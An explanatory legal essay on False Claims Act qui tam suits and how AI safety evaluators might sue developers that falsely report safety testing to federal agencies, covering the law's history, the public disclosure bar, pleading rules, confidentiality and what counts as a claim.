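# Whistleblower lawsuits by employees over AI developers' safety compliance

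## How an employee can sue on the government's behalf

In the United States, a private person who knows that a company has obtained government money by false statements can sue the company on the government's behalf and keep a share of what the government recovers. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit and the person who brings it the relator. Nearly all qui tam suits rest on the False Claims Act, a federal statute that penalises knowingly false claims for government money. Relators are often employees, because employees see records that outsiders don't.

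Suppose an AI developer sells a model to a federal agency, promises to run a certain safety test on it, and then falsely reports that it ran the test. The agency is unlikely to find out by itself, but an employee who tests the developer's models for danger might know within the week. The False Claims Act might allow that employee to sue on the government's behalf. Whether the suit would succeed depends on rules that Congress and the courts developed mostly for military suppliers and hospitals.

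### Why Congress pays people to sue

"Qui tam" is short for a Latin phrase that the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013) translates roughly as "he who prosecutes for himself as well as for the King." The practice dates back to at least 695, when King Wihtred of Kent promised half the fine to anyone who informed on a man working on the Sabbath. By the sixteenth century England had a great many such statutes, and professional informers made a living by finding forgotten laws and threatening to sue unless somebody paid them off. Londoners hated these informers so much that in 1566 Elizabeth I issued a proclamation to protect them from mobs.

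Congress passed the False Claims Act in March 1863, during the Civil War. An offender owed $2,000 plus double the government's loss, and the relator, the private person who brought the suit, took half. Senator Howard, who steered the bill through the Senate, told his colleagues that this reward would tempt one conspirator to betray another, which he called "setting a rogue to catch a rogue." In 1885, a federal court in Oregon still favored such suits, writing that prosecutions driven by private gain compare with ordinary ones "as the enterprising privateer does to the slow-going public vessel."

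This reasoning holds only if the relator brings the government something it lacks. By 1942 Attorney General Biddle thought relators were failing to do so. He complained to Congress that they were taking their allegations from the government's own indictments and then asking for a reward, and he wanted the qui tam provisions repealed. In 1943 Congress instead barred suits based on information the government already had and cut the relator's share from half to at most 25 percent, or 10 percent where the government ran the case. It also required relators to hand over their evidence and wait 60 days while the government decided whether to take over the suit, a waiting period that is still in the law.

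In 1986 Congress reversed course and strengthened the law. A Senate committee reported that 45 of the 100 largest defence contractors had been under investigation for fraud the year before, and the Justice Department estimated, very roughly, that fraud consumed between 1 and 10 percent of the federal budget. Congress raised the damages from double to triple and the relator's maximum share to 30 percent. It also gave employees a right to sue an employer who punishes them for reporting. The House committee justified this right with what is now the argument for the whole scheme. Often only an employee can bring the fraud to light, and an employee who expects to lose her job over it may well keep quiet.

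### From sealed complaint to settlement

A relator brings a qui tam suit in the government's name, which is why such cases have titles like *United States ex rel. Jackson*; "ex rel." abbreviates the Latin for "on the relation of". Under section 3730 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, she files her complaint in a federal court under seal, so that neither the public nor the company can see it. She also sends the government a copy, with a written disclosure of substantially all the material evidence she has. According to a Justice Department primer on the Act (2011), she sends one set of these papers to the U.S. Attorney in the district where she files and another to the Attorney General.

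The seal lasts at least 60 days. The Justice Department must investigate during that time and can ask the judge for extensions if it shows good cause. Congress set no limit on these extensions, so an employer can go a long time without knowing that a relator is suing it, possibly while she still works there. Once she has filed, no other private person may sue on the same facts.

Before the seal period ends, the government must decide whether to intervene. If it does, its lawyers take over the suit. The employee who filed it, called the relator, remains a party, but her actions don't bind the government, and the judge can limit her witnesses if she interferes with the government's case. The government can also settle over her objection, provided the judge finds the terms fair, adequate and reasonable.

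If the government declines, the relator has the right to carry on alone. She pays her own way as she goes. If she wins, the defendant must cover her reasonable legal fees and expenses; if she loses and the judge finds that her suit was clearly frivolous or meant to harass, she may have to pay the defendant's. The government can ask for copies of everything the parties file, can come back into the case later for good cause, and can even seek to end it against her wishes. (Companies argue that the Constitution forbids handing government litigation to private people at all, though a federal appeals court rejected one version of that argument in September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*.)

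A suit that the government declines to take can also last more than a decade. Bloomberg Government's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority* describes a case in which a relator accused Wisconsin Bell of defrauding a federal programme that subsidises internet access. After the Justice Department declined to take the case, judges dismissed it in 2011, revived it in 2014, dismissed it again in 2022 and revived it again in 2024. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on one question and the case went back to the trial court.

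What the relator earns depends mainly on who did the work:

| What happens | Relator's share of the recovery |
|---|---|
| The government intervenes | 15–25 percent, according to how much she contributed |
| The government declines and she carries on | 25–30 percent |
| The government intervenes, but the suit rests mainly on information already public | At most 10 percent |
| She planned and initiated the fraud herself | Whatever lower share the judge thinks right |
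| A court convicts her of a crime for her part in it | Nothing |

Brian Markus, a former employee of the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, accused the company of misrepresenting its compliance with the cybersecurity rules in its federal contracts. He litigated the case himself, and Aerojet agreed to settle for $9 million on the second day of trial. Markus's share was $2.61 million, according to the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million to Resolve False Claims Act* (2022). His 29 percent share was near the top of the range for someone who litigates such a case alone.

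The other relator was Director of Security at ILC Dover, a defence and aerospace supplier. He alleged that he had raised the company's failings internally and that management did nothing. Here the Justice Department did intervene, though only against ILC and its sister company, and only to settle. The two companies agreed to pay $13 million without admitting liability, and he will receive $2.35 million, about 18 percent. These figures come from the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). The Justice Department announced a similar share, $851,000 of a $4.6 million settlement, for a relator at another contractor, MORSECORP.

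### What the relator has to prove

A relator who goes to trial must prove four elements, each to the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. The definitions are in section 3729 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code.

- There must be a claim, which is a request for government money or property, such as an invoice or a draw-down on a grant.
- The claim must be false or fraudulent, or must depend on a false record or statement.
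- The falsehood must be material, meaning that it tended to influence the government's decision to pay, or could have influenced it.
- The company must have acted knowingly, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth and needs no intent to defraud.

A company that loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty.

A claim is clearly false when a company bills for goods it never delivered. Falsity is harder to see when the invoice lists the right product at the agreed price but the company has broken a condition of the contract. Lawyers then look for a certification, which is a statement, made outright or implied by asking for payment, that the company has met a legal or contractual requirement. Most conceivable AI safety cases would be of this harder kind, since the agency does get a working model for its money.

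Under these elements, the Act covers money obtained by deceit, not danger as such. A developer that sells the government a recklessly unsafe product has made no false claim if it is candid about the risks, but one that lied about testing may have made a false claim even if its product is safe.

### How much money, and from whom

The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* lists 31 new qui tam suits in fiscal 1987, the first year in its tables. In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, relators filed 1,297, passing the record of 980 set the year before. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, total recoveries under the Act that year were more than $6.8 billion, the highest for any year, and over $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits filed that year or earlier.

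Both records need some discounting. The Anti-Fraud Coalition, a whistleblower advocacy group, points out in *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* that the $6.8 billion includes judgments under appeal on which the government has yet to collect anything, among them $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. The Justice Department pays relators out of what it has collected, which may partly explain why their awards for the year were only $330 million, about 6 percent of the qui tam total and far below the usual minimum of 15 percent. The number of suits includes some filed by relators who are not insiders. Experts quoted in Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* describe people using AI to comb public data for possible cases and filing on what they find, a practice similar to the one Biddle complained about. A safety evaluator with first-hand knowledge of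 a skipped test is the older kind of relator, which Congress had in mind in 1986.

A qui tam suit has usually been a much poorer prospect without the government's backing. Since October 1986, qui tam suits have brought in about $61 billion, 87 percent of it from suits that the government took over or otherwise pursued. Fiscal 2025 looks like an exception, with $2.3 billion from suits the government had declined, but all except $14 million of that was in health care, where one very large judgment can greatly change the total. These figures count dollars, not wins, so they don't directly measure a relator's odds of winning.

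Health care accounts for most of the money, over $5.7 billion of the fiscal 2025 total, but no longer for most of the new suits. Of the suits filed that year, 458 concerned the Department of Health and Human Services, 41 the Department of Defense, and 798 neither. The cases most like an AI safety case are probably those about cybersecurity, where a contract sets technical requirements and someone inside the company knows that it hasn't met them. There are few of these cases. Arnold & Porter counted 17 settlements by November 2026 under the initiative that the Justice Department began in 2021 to pursue them, and relators had started 11 of the 17.

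### Other things an employee might do

People often use "whistleblower lawsuit" to mean a retaliation claim, in which an employee sues on her own behalf because her employer dismissed or punished her for reporting. The False Claims Act also allows these claims, and the employee's remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. She can bring a retaliation claim alongside a qui tam suit, as Brook Jackson did. In September 2020 Jackson went to work for Ventavia, a contractor that ran three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, then told the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia dismissed her the same day, about two weeks after she started. In her complaint of January 2021, she accused Pfizer, Ventavia and a third company of defrauding the government, and Ventavia alone of retaliating against her. Judge Don Willett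 (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, ruled against her on both claims, on different grounds.

The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would protect the jobs of people at AI companies who report dangers, but would not let them sue for the government. Senator Chuck Grassley, who also led the 1986 amendments, introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026; it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

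An employee can also send a tip to an agency that pays for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock and bond markets, runs the best-known programme. The tipster may receive a large award, but the agency alone decides whether to act, and if it does nothing, the tipster can't sue in its place. Environmentalists once tried to sue under a law on rivers and harbours, arguing that its old reward clause implied a right to do so. The courts generally rejected that argument. The Congressional Research Service summarises the cases as holding that a qui tam suit exists only where Congress has created one.

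Unlike the plaintiff in an ordinary lawsuit, a relator doesn't need to have been harmed herself, because she sues in the government's place over an injury to the government. That matters a good deal for AI testing, since a tester who sees her employer skip a test usually hasn't been harmed herself.

### Safety evaluators, and an invented case

A safety evaluator tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, either on the developer's staff or under contract. She might spend a week trying to get a new model to help with a cyberattack, record how much it helped, and write up the result for the people who decide whether to release it.

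Her work feeds into two documents that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, commonly publish. In a safety framework, the developer commits in advance to test for particular risks and to respond to given results in specified ways, such as adding safeguards or holding the model back. A system card is published with a particular model and reports the test results. Neither document is a request for money, so a false statement in a system card matters under the False Claims Act only when the developer also asks the government to pay and the falsehood bears on that payment.

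In this invented case, a developer sells a federal agency access to its model for $12 million a year, invoiced at $1 million a month. The contract requires the developer to run a specified misuse test on each new version of the model, to check whether people can get it to help them do harm. The developer skips the test for one version but tells the agency that the test was done. A safety evaluator sees this happen. The developer then sends six more monthly invoices.

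The six invoices are for $6 million of federal money, and the report about the test is untrue. The evaluator could file a sealed complaint describing what she knows, and the developer might keep sending invoices for months before learning of it. The agency's staff might keep using the untested version for just as long. But the Justice Department would have her evidence from the start, and if it passed the warning on, the agency could insist on the missing test well before any court decided who owed what.

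## Whether safety evaluators can be the ones who sue

Section 3730 of *Title 31* of the United States Code allows "a person" to bring a qui tam suit and doesn't require that person to work for the company she accuses. *Senate Report 99-345* (1986), written in support of that year's amendments, gave the aim as encouraging "any individual knowing of Government fraud" to come forward. Companies can bring these suits too, and Relator, LLC, a California company, has filed several.

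Congress barred very few people from suing. A member of the armed forces can't sue another member over something that arose from military service, and nobody can sue over a matter on which the government is already suing the company or seeking a civil penalty. So a safety evaluator is eligible almost regardless of who employs her. The rules more likely to stop her concern whether the public already has her information, whether another relator has filed first, and whether she knows enough about the money.

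### When the facts are already public

The public disclosure bar requires a judge to dismiss a qui tam suit if substantially the same allegations or transactions have already come out in a federal hearing to which the government is a party, in a federal report, audit or investigation, or in the news media. It is the modern version of a rule Congress wrote in 1943 to stop relators from copying the government's indictments.

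A court will not dismiss the suit under the bar if the government objects or if the relator shows that she is an "original source". She qualifies if she gave the government her information before it became public. She also qualifies if she has independent knowledge that materially adds to the public account and she gave it to the government before she sued.

Often the public knows some of the background but not the fraud itself. Courts distinguish the two with a formula, which appears in *Relator, LLC v. Erskine* (2026), a decision of the Ninth Circuit. That is the federal appeals court for California and other western states, so it would probably hear many cases about AI developers. In the formula, Z is the fraud, and X and Y are the facts from which a reader could infer it. If Z is not public, the bar applies only if both X and Y are.

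In the invented case, X is the developer's assurance that it ran the misuse test on the new version, and Y is its failure to run it. A false system card discloses X at most, because its readers have no way of learning that the assurance is untrue. The card alone therefore shouldn't bar the evaluator's suit, however a court classifies it as a publication.

The bar becomes a real threat once the press reports Y. If a newspaper reports, citing unnamed employees, that the developer rushed its safety testing before a release, the court must decide how closely the article has to match the lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit has been fairly generous to relators on this point. In *Erskine* it faulted the trial judge for comparing the two "at the highest level of generality". It relied on its earlier ruling for Steven Mateski, a Raytheon engineer who sued over a weather-satellite sensor. Public reports had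 revealed some of what he alleged, but none had his specific examples or level of detail. According to JAMS's *9th Circuit rejects broad public disclosure bar in whistleblower cases*, the same court ruled in September 2025 for a relator suing Biotronik, which makes cardiac implants, even though the *New York Times* had described the conduct and there had been two earlier suits.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, looks stricter. *Eleventh Circuit Addresses the False Claims Act Public-Disclosure Bar* (Lehm, 2025) describes a suit accusing an airport operator of falsely certifying that it met the conditions of its federal grants. Local and trade papers had reported the possible violations years before, and the court upheld the suit's dismissal. Even in this circuit, an evaluator who could produce a version number, a date and an empty test log would probably add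 something material to a newspaper's story, but one who could only confirm the story might not.

Courts disagree about whether a company's own web page counts as "news media". This could decide a case in which the facts showing the fraud were published in two different places. Suppose the agency had released the contract, with its testing requirement, as a federal report, and the developer had admitted in an appendix to its system card that nobody had run the test on this version. A careful reader could see from the two documents that the developer shouldn't have been billing as if it had complied.

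In *Erskine*, the Ninth Circuit held that a mortgage lender's web page wasn't news media. The judges started with dictionaries from 1986, when Congress wrote the phrase, and observed that a restaurant posting its dinner menu isn't publishing news. For websites with mixed purposes, they told trial judges to ask whether the site exists mainly to inform the public about recent events, whether its publisher writes mostly about itself or about others, and whether people would call it news media in everyday speech.

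The Eleventh Circuit's *United States ex rel. Osheroff v. Humana, Inc* (2015) reached the opposite conclusion. Marc Osheroff, who ran medical office buildings in Miami, accused local health clinics of luring patients with free lunches, limousine rides and salon services. The court treated one clinic's website as sufficient public disclosure of what it was giving away. The same court later counted three online blog articles as news media, according to Justia's *Jacobs v. JP Morgan Chase Bank N.A* (2024).

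The Ninth Circuit's reading is closer to how people use the words "news media", and Nassar (2023) had already argued in *Modern Public Disclosure* that courts were misreading them. An AI developer's site is a harder case than a mortgage lender's because developers announce new models there and reporters treat the announcements as news, but the developer is still writing mostly about itself. On these precedents, I think a system card probably counts as news media in Florida but not in California. The practical difference may be small, since newspapers go through important system cards soon after release and a newspaper article counts as news media everywhere. The Supreme Court declined to hear Biotronik's appeal in May 2026, so the courts still disagree.

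### Five people who might sue

The staff evaluator in the invented case is in the strongest position. She knows about the skipped test from her own work, the public doesn't know about it, and she can give the government her evidence before anyone publishes it. Her most likely obstacle is a colleague who has already sued on the same facts, because the first-to-file rule then blocks her suit. Since the colleague's suit would be under seal, she may not find out about it for a year or more. Two evaluators who saw the same thing would do better to file together and agree how to split the award.

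The Supreme Court held in 2015, in a case against the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, that the rule stops applying once the first suit is over. Appeals courts disagree about whether a vague first complaint can block a detailed second one. The Sixth Circuit has held that a first complaint without the detail that pleading rules require does not block later ones, while the D.C. Circuit has held that it can.

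An evaluator who wrote the false report herself can still sue. A judge can reduce a relator's share for having "planned and initiated" the fraud, but a junior tester who typed "completed" because her manager told her to took part without planning it, so her share probably wouldn't be reduced under that provision. Her own liability is a more serious worry, because anyone who knowingly makes a false record to support a claim can be liable under the Act. If she were criminally convicted for her part, she would be removed from the suit, though the government could continue without her.

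A former employee has the same right to sue, and leaving the company doesn't make her knowledge any less independent. But she loses access to new company records, and some people try to fill that gap with public ones. The Federal Bar Association's *Turning Square Corners* (2026) describes a man who sued Health Management Systems after it dismissed him, building much of his case from public announcements, securities filings and letters obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The trial court found that he wasn't an original source for one set of claims and had pleaded the other too vaguely. It ordered him to pay the company's legal fees because it thought his claims were clearly frivolous. A former evaluator who relied on what she saw at work would be in a very different position.

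The tester at an outside firm doesn't need to be the developer's employee to sue either, and the Act also protects contractors from retaliation. But she may see only her own part of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The tester might know that the published account left out a serious failure she found, but not know what the developer told the agency. Her firm could sue in its own name, as Relator, LLC does, but Congress defined an original source as "an individual", so if the press had already reported the story, the tester might be the safer plaintiff.

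The fourth person works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Suppose she discovers that a developer gave an agency false test results. Congress didn't exclude federal civilian employees from suing, and most appeals courts that have considered the question let them sue. In 2003 the full Tenth Circuit allowed a postmaster to sue over a postage fraud she had uncovered while doing her job.

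The original-source exception might be harder for a CAISI tester to use. It requires that she gave her information to the government voluntarily, and in 1995 the full Ninth Circuit held that an auditor in a federal inspector general's office hadn't done so, because the government paid him to report fraud. A tester whose duties included reporting her results would face the same objection. She would also be more likely than other evaluators to need the exception, since a published CAISI report on the model would count as a federal report. Ethics rules also restrict federal employees from using non-public information for private gain. Reporting to her own inspector general would be much simpler, but she wouldn't receive any money for it.

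The fifth person has read only the system card. She may sue, but she has very little to allege, since a false card looks just like a true one. Sometimes a card contradicts itself, for example by giving results for a new version from a test dated before that version existed. She might build a complaint on that, but she'd still have to connect the discrepancy to fraud, and that inference can easily fail, as it did in *Erskine*. Relator, LLC claimed that the lender had inflated its headcount, because it had reported 432 people and its 5,000-square-foot headquarters could comfortably hold only 33, but the lender had ten other offices. The Ninth Circuit called the claim speculation, although it gave Relator another chance to amend its complaint.

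She could also test the released model herself. Her results would be independent knowledge, but they could show at most that the safeguards failed. The developer might still have run the required test honestly and missed the problem.

### Connecting the skipped test to an invoice

Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who alleges fraud to describe it "with particularity". Judges usually expect plaintiffs to state who made the false statement, what it was, when and where they made it, and why it was false. Plaintiffs can allege knowledge and intent in general terms. The rule protects companies from damaging accusations by people who hope to find the evidence later.

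A relator can't normally use the court's power to demand the company's documents until her complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. A safety evaluator can describe the skipped test down to the day it should have run, but she may never have seen the contract, and in a large company she almost certainly hasn't seen an invoice. Because the Act penalises false claims for money, courts have had to decide whether she must identify an actual invoice in her complaint.

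Many appeals courts don't require a whistleblower to present an actual false bill. In a 2009 Texas case, a newly hired psychiatrist alleged that two colleagues had told him over dinner how they billed for hospital visits that never took place. The Fifth Circuit let his suit go ahead without the bills because he gave specific details of the scheme and reliable signs that bills had gone out. The Third, Ninth and D.C. Circuits, among others, take a similar approach.

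A Seventh Circuit decision from the same year is closer to AI testing. Curtis Lusby, an engineer at Rolls-Royce, alleged that engine parts the company had sold to the military didn't meet the contract's specifications. He knew the parts and the contracts but hadn't seen the invoices. The court didn't think a relator had to produce invoices at the outset, since one could reasonably infer that a company that delivered parts and was paid had asked for the money.

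Elsewhere the same complaint might fail. Cathy Owsley, a quality-assurance nurse at a home-health company in Ohio, alleged that patient assessments had been altered to increase payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. In 2021 the Sixth Circuit accepted that she had described a fraudulent scheme in considerable detail, but it rejected her suit because she hadn't given enough information for the company to identify any particular claim for payment. Her job was similar to a safety evaluator's, because she checked the quality of other people's records.

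The Sixth Circuit makes an exception for relators with personal knowledge of billing, and the Eleventh looks for a comparable sign of reliability. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and Maryland, requires either a specific claim or a scheme that must have led to one. In 2022, the Supreme Court declined to settle the matter.

The developer in the invented case bills $1 million every month for a service the agency is using. If the evaluator knows this, her complaint would probably survive in the Fifth, Seventh or Ninth Circuit, and might well survive in the Fourth, because the developer could hardly have been paid without sending invoices. In the Sixth, she'd want to include at least one invoice number or date. She may have some choice of circuit, since a relator can sue wherever the company does business, and a California developer with a customer in Washington would have trouble objecting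 to a court in either place.

She needs more than the invoice, though. Her complaint has to connect four things: the contract term that required the test, the test that nobody ran, the report in which the developer told the agency otherwise, and a later request for payment. The first and third may be the hardest for her to find. A colleague in sales might have forwarded her the agency's testing requirements, or asked her for a paragraph to put in the report. Public spending records may give the contract's number, value and dates. Looking these up shouldn't bring the public disclosure bar down on her, because a contract record can't tell anyone that the developer skipped a test. (The relators in the cybersecurity settlements were often people whose jobs covered both the technical rules and the company's assurances about them.)

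While the suit is under seal, the Justice Department can fill some of the gap by ordering the company to hand over documents, without waiting for a judge to rule on the complaint. It has issued more than 1,000 such demands in each of the last four years, according to an official cited by the Federal Bar Association. It may share what it obtains with the relator if it thinks its investigation requires this. But the Department must first find the evaluator's account interesting enough to request documents.

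### Confidential documents and model weights

Almost every safety evaluator will have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the best evidence of a skipped test is likely to be an internal log or message that the agreement covers. Yet a relator, who sues on the government's behalf, must give the government her evidence. Many courts therefore refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a relator who took documents reasonably related to her suit. In one California case, former sales staff of the device maker Masimo attached internal documents to their complaint. The judge declined to strike the documents because the relators had taken only those relevant to the alleged fraud.

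This protection has limits. Before Mary Cafasso left her job at General Dynamics, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of files, including trade secrets, privileged legal advice and sensitive government information. The company sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and won, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment in 2011. The court left open whether relators should have a public-policy defence, but said that anyone claiming one would have to show why taking each kind of document was reasonably necessary. Cafasso's own suit against the company also failed. Her complaint didn't identify a particular false claim, and the trial judge refused to let her replace it with a 733-page version because it was far too long.

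An evaluator who saves the test log and her manager's email telling her to report the test as done is much more like the Masimo relators, while one who copies the whole evaluation server on her last day is more like Cafasso. Courts are also less forgiving of someone who borrowed a password to get files than of someone who kept files she saw in the course of her job.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity from trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a complaint filed under seal. This is useful to an evaluator because a developer's unpublished test methods could easily be trade secrets. The immunity doesn't cover giving a secret to a journalist or breaking into a system to get it.

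Planning a lawsuit is also not a good reason to take model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone with suitable hardware could use to run it. Weights may be the most valuable trade secret a developer owns, and they would be nearly useless as evidence because they can't show whether someone ran a particular test. If the case depended on the model's behaviour, the Justice Department could demand access from the developer. Transcripts of misuse tests need similar care, since those from successful attempts may contain working instructions for an attack. A description of the transcripts would usually be enough for a complaint.

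The 2016 law doesn't authorise anyone to disclose classified material, and filing a complaint under seal doesn't make it lawful to keep such material at a courthouse. An evaluator who tested a model for an intelligence agency would need her lawyer to arrange a secure channel with the Justice Department before putting anything classified in writing. Even then, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege and withhold evidence that her case depended on.

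Severance agreements can also be an obstacle, because companies often ask departing employees to give up all claims. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce such a release against a relator whose allegations were unknown to the government when he signed, because enforcing it would have let the company pay to keep the fraud hidden. In 2010 the Fourth Circuit enforced one against Mark Radcliffe, a former sales manager at Purdue Pharma, because the government was already investigating the same allegations when he signed. An evaluator who signed a severance release before anyone in government knew about the skipped test would have the stronger argument against enforcing it.

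### Insiders and data miners

The typical relator is becoming less like a safety evaluator. Husch Blackwell's *2026 Mid-Year FCA Update* (2026) reports that "data miners", the Justice Department's term for people and companies that search public data for possible cases, have brought more than 45 percent of qui tam suits since fiscal 2024. Over 780 new suits of all kinds had been filed in fiscal 2026 by April, a pace that would break the 2025 record.

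Many of the data miners' suits concern the Paycheck Protection Program, under which the government made forgivable loans to businesses during the pandemic. Relator, LLC's suits are among them and show how uncertain the public disclosure bar is for people who work from public records. In January 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed its suit against the lender Nations Direct because a government website and the news organisation ProPublica had together published the essential facts. In July the Ninth Circuit let a very similar theory survive in *Erskine*. It held that a lender's industry code didn't reveal that the lender was ineligible, because some lenders fell within exceptions.

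On April 30, 2026, the Justice Department announced a policy on data miners called FOCUS (Fraud Oversight through Careful Use of Statistics). In *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*, the department welcomed data miners' help but promised priority to those who check their findings before filing, know the rules of the programme concerned and make legally sufficient allegations. Data miners can meet the department's civil fraud lawyers to explain why the patterns they look for reliably indicate fraud, but they don't have to do so before suing. Justin Lugar, a former federal prosecutor, told Law360 that good data work has to substitute for "having an insider talking about the fraud".

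An evaluator with first-hand evidence doesn't need a substitute for it, and FOCUS imposes no requirements on her. But the number of other suits could still hurt her. Gejaa Gobena, another former prosecutor, told Law360 that he thinks the government is "getting overwhelmed". Each new complaint leaves lawyers less time for hers.

Someone else could also sue before she does. No public database records which misuse tests a developer skipped, so data mining is unlikely to uncover her case. But somebody could use AI to compare every published system card with every public federal contract and sue over any mismatches. Most of those suits would probably be weak. If one named her employer's contract and alleged that the testing was false, though, it might block hers in some courts, even if the stranger who filed it knew much less than she did.

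## Government money: what counts as a claim and what a suit is worth

A lie to the government about safety violates the False Claims Act only if there is also a claim for government money or property, except where the lie hides a debt to the government. A safety evaluator deciding whether to sue therefore needs to know how the government pays her employer. She should also know roughly how much it pays, because some of these suits would be worth millions of dollars to her and others less than a month's salary.

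### The definition and how money reaches developers

The U.S. Code's *False claims* (2021) defines a claim as "any request or demand, whether under a contract or otherwise, for money or property" that is made to a federal officer, employee or agent, or in some cases to somebody else. A request to somebody else, such as a contractor or a university with a federal grant, counts only if the money is for use on the government's behalf or to advance a government programme or interest, and the government has provided or will reimburse some of it. It makes no difference whether the government still owns the money.

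Congress excluded from the definition of a claim any request for money that the government has already paid to someone as federal wages or unrestricted income support. A soldier who buys a chatbot subscription out of her pay is spending her own money, so the developer's bill to her isn't a claim.

In the invented case, each of the six monthly invoices to the agency is a claim.

The Defense Department buys much of its experimental technology through "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created so that the military could pay for research and prototypes without following most procurement rules. These agreements aren't legally procurement contracts, but a developer that requests a milestone payment under one has still made a claim, because the definition covers requests made under a contract "or otherwise." A developer that bills by milestone instead of by month may make fewer claims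 for the same amount of money, and so risk fewer penalties.

Research grants are usually paid in instalments, and a grantee makes a claim each time it draws money down. Grant money can also reach developers that never applied for a grant. If a university lab uses its National Science Foundation grant to buy access to a model, the developer is billing a grantee for work that advances a government programme, and the government provided the money. That bill appears to meet the definition of a claim even if the developer doesn't know the money is the government's, though its ignorance would make the rest of a fraud case harder to prove.

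A subcontractor bills another company, which passes the cost on to the government. The Act penalises anyone who "causes" a false claim as well as anyone who presents one, so a developer can't avoid liability by letting an innocent company send the invoice. The work the other company is doing matters more than who sends the invoice. The developer's bill is probably a claim if a defence contractor buys model access for a military project and charges it to the government, but probably not if the contractor buys access for its marketing department, even though most of its income comes from the military.

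Agencies can also get models through cloud companies or integrators, firms that assemble other companies' technology into a working system. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* describes how one integrator, GDIT, moved work for the Medicare agency onto Amazon's cloud at a price negotiated in advance by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. A developer that sells its model this way might never bill the government itself.

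Resale probably doesn't protect the developer from liability, but it can change the number of penalties. In a 1976 Supreme Court case, a subcontractor had supplied falsely marked electron tubes in three shipments, and the main contractor had billed the government for them in 35 invoices. The Court imposed three penalties on the subcontractor, because it had committed three wrongful acts and had no control over how many invoices the main contractor sent. By the same reasoning, a developer that misled a cloud company might owe a penalty for each bill it sent that company, or perhaps only one for the false report, but probably not one for every invoice the cloud company sent to an agency.

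### How little federal money is enough

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Wisconsin Bell, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Heath* (2025) that a request for money can count as a claim even if the government provided only part of the money. The case concerned E-Rate, a programme that pays between 20 and 90 percent of what schools and libraries are charged for internet and phone services. Phone companies may not charge a school more than they charge similar customers. Todd Heath, a phone-bill auditor, accused Wisconsin Bell of breaking this rule for more than a decade.

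Justice Elena Kagan gave an example of the harm. If the proper price is $1,000 and a school is entitled to a 60 percent subsidy, the E-Rate fund should pay $600. If the company charges $1,500, the fund pays $900 and the school also pays too much.

Wisconsin Bell replied that none of this was government money. Federal law requires phone companies to pay into the fund, and a private non-profit corporation runs it. But during the years in question the Treasury had also put in more than $100 million. Federal agencies had collected about half of that from phone companies as overdue contributions, interest and penalties. The rest came from settlements and criminal restitution in Justice Department cases over wrongdoing in the programme.

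The company argued that the government had only passed along other people's money. Kagan answered that an exam proctor who hands out pencils "provides" them even though the school bought them. She also thought the government had done more than that, because the money might never have arrived without its efforts. The definition requires only that the government provide "any portion" of the money, so Heath could continue his suit.

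The Court didn't decide whether the non-profit was a federal agent, or whether a federal legal requirement to pay made the phone companies' own contributions government money. In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas stressed that the government had generated the $100 million itself, and he didn't think the Court had ruled on a case in which the government was only a conduit. He also mentioned a 1998 Eighth Circuit decision about a private trust fund for cleaning up hazardous waste. The government had helped negotiate the fund's creation, but the Treasury had put nothing into it, so requests for the fund's money weren't claims.

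Suppose a research institute buys model access from a pool of money that is 99 percent corporate donations and 1 percent a federal grant for the same work. After *Wisconsin Bell*, a developer's $1 million bill to that institute would probably be a claim. A bill to a testing body that developers fund entirely would probably not be a claim, even if a federal agency had encouraged them to set it up.

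The justices didn't say how to calculate damages when the government has paid only a small share. If the institute received nothing of value for its $1 million, the government's loss might be the full $1 million or only its $10,000 share. An evaluator could therefore have a valid claim that is hardly worth pursuing.

### What probably falls outside

Consumers and ordinary businesses pay developers with their own money. A developer that lied to them about its safety tests might have broken consumer-protection law, but nobody could bring a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act over those sales.

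CAISI, the government's AI testing office, also works with developers under agreements that involve no payment. A developer that gave CAISI doctored test results would be deceiving the government without asking it for money. That might be a crime, because federal law punishes knowingly false statements to federal agencies on matters of consequence, but a private person can't prosecute it.

The same doctored results could become part of a false claim if they later helped the developer make a sale, even if the developer never gave them directly to the paying agency. Suppose an agency required a satisfactory CAISI evaluation before it would buy a model. If the developer used doctored results to obtain one and then invoiced the agency, a relator could connect the deception to a payment.

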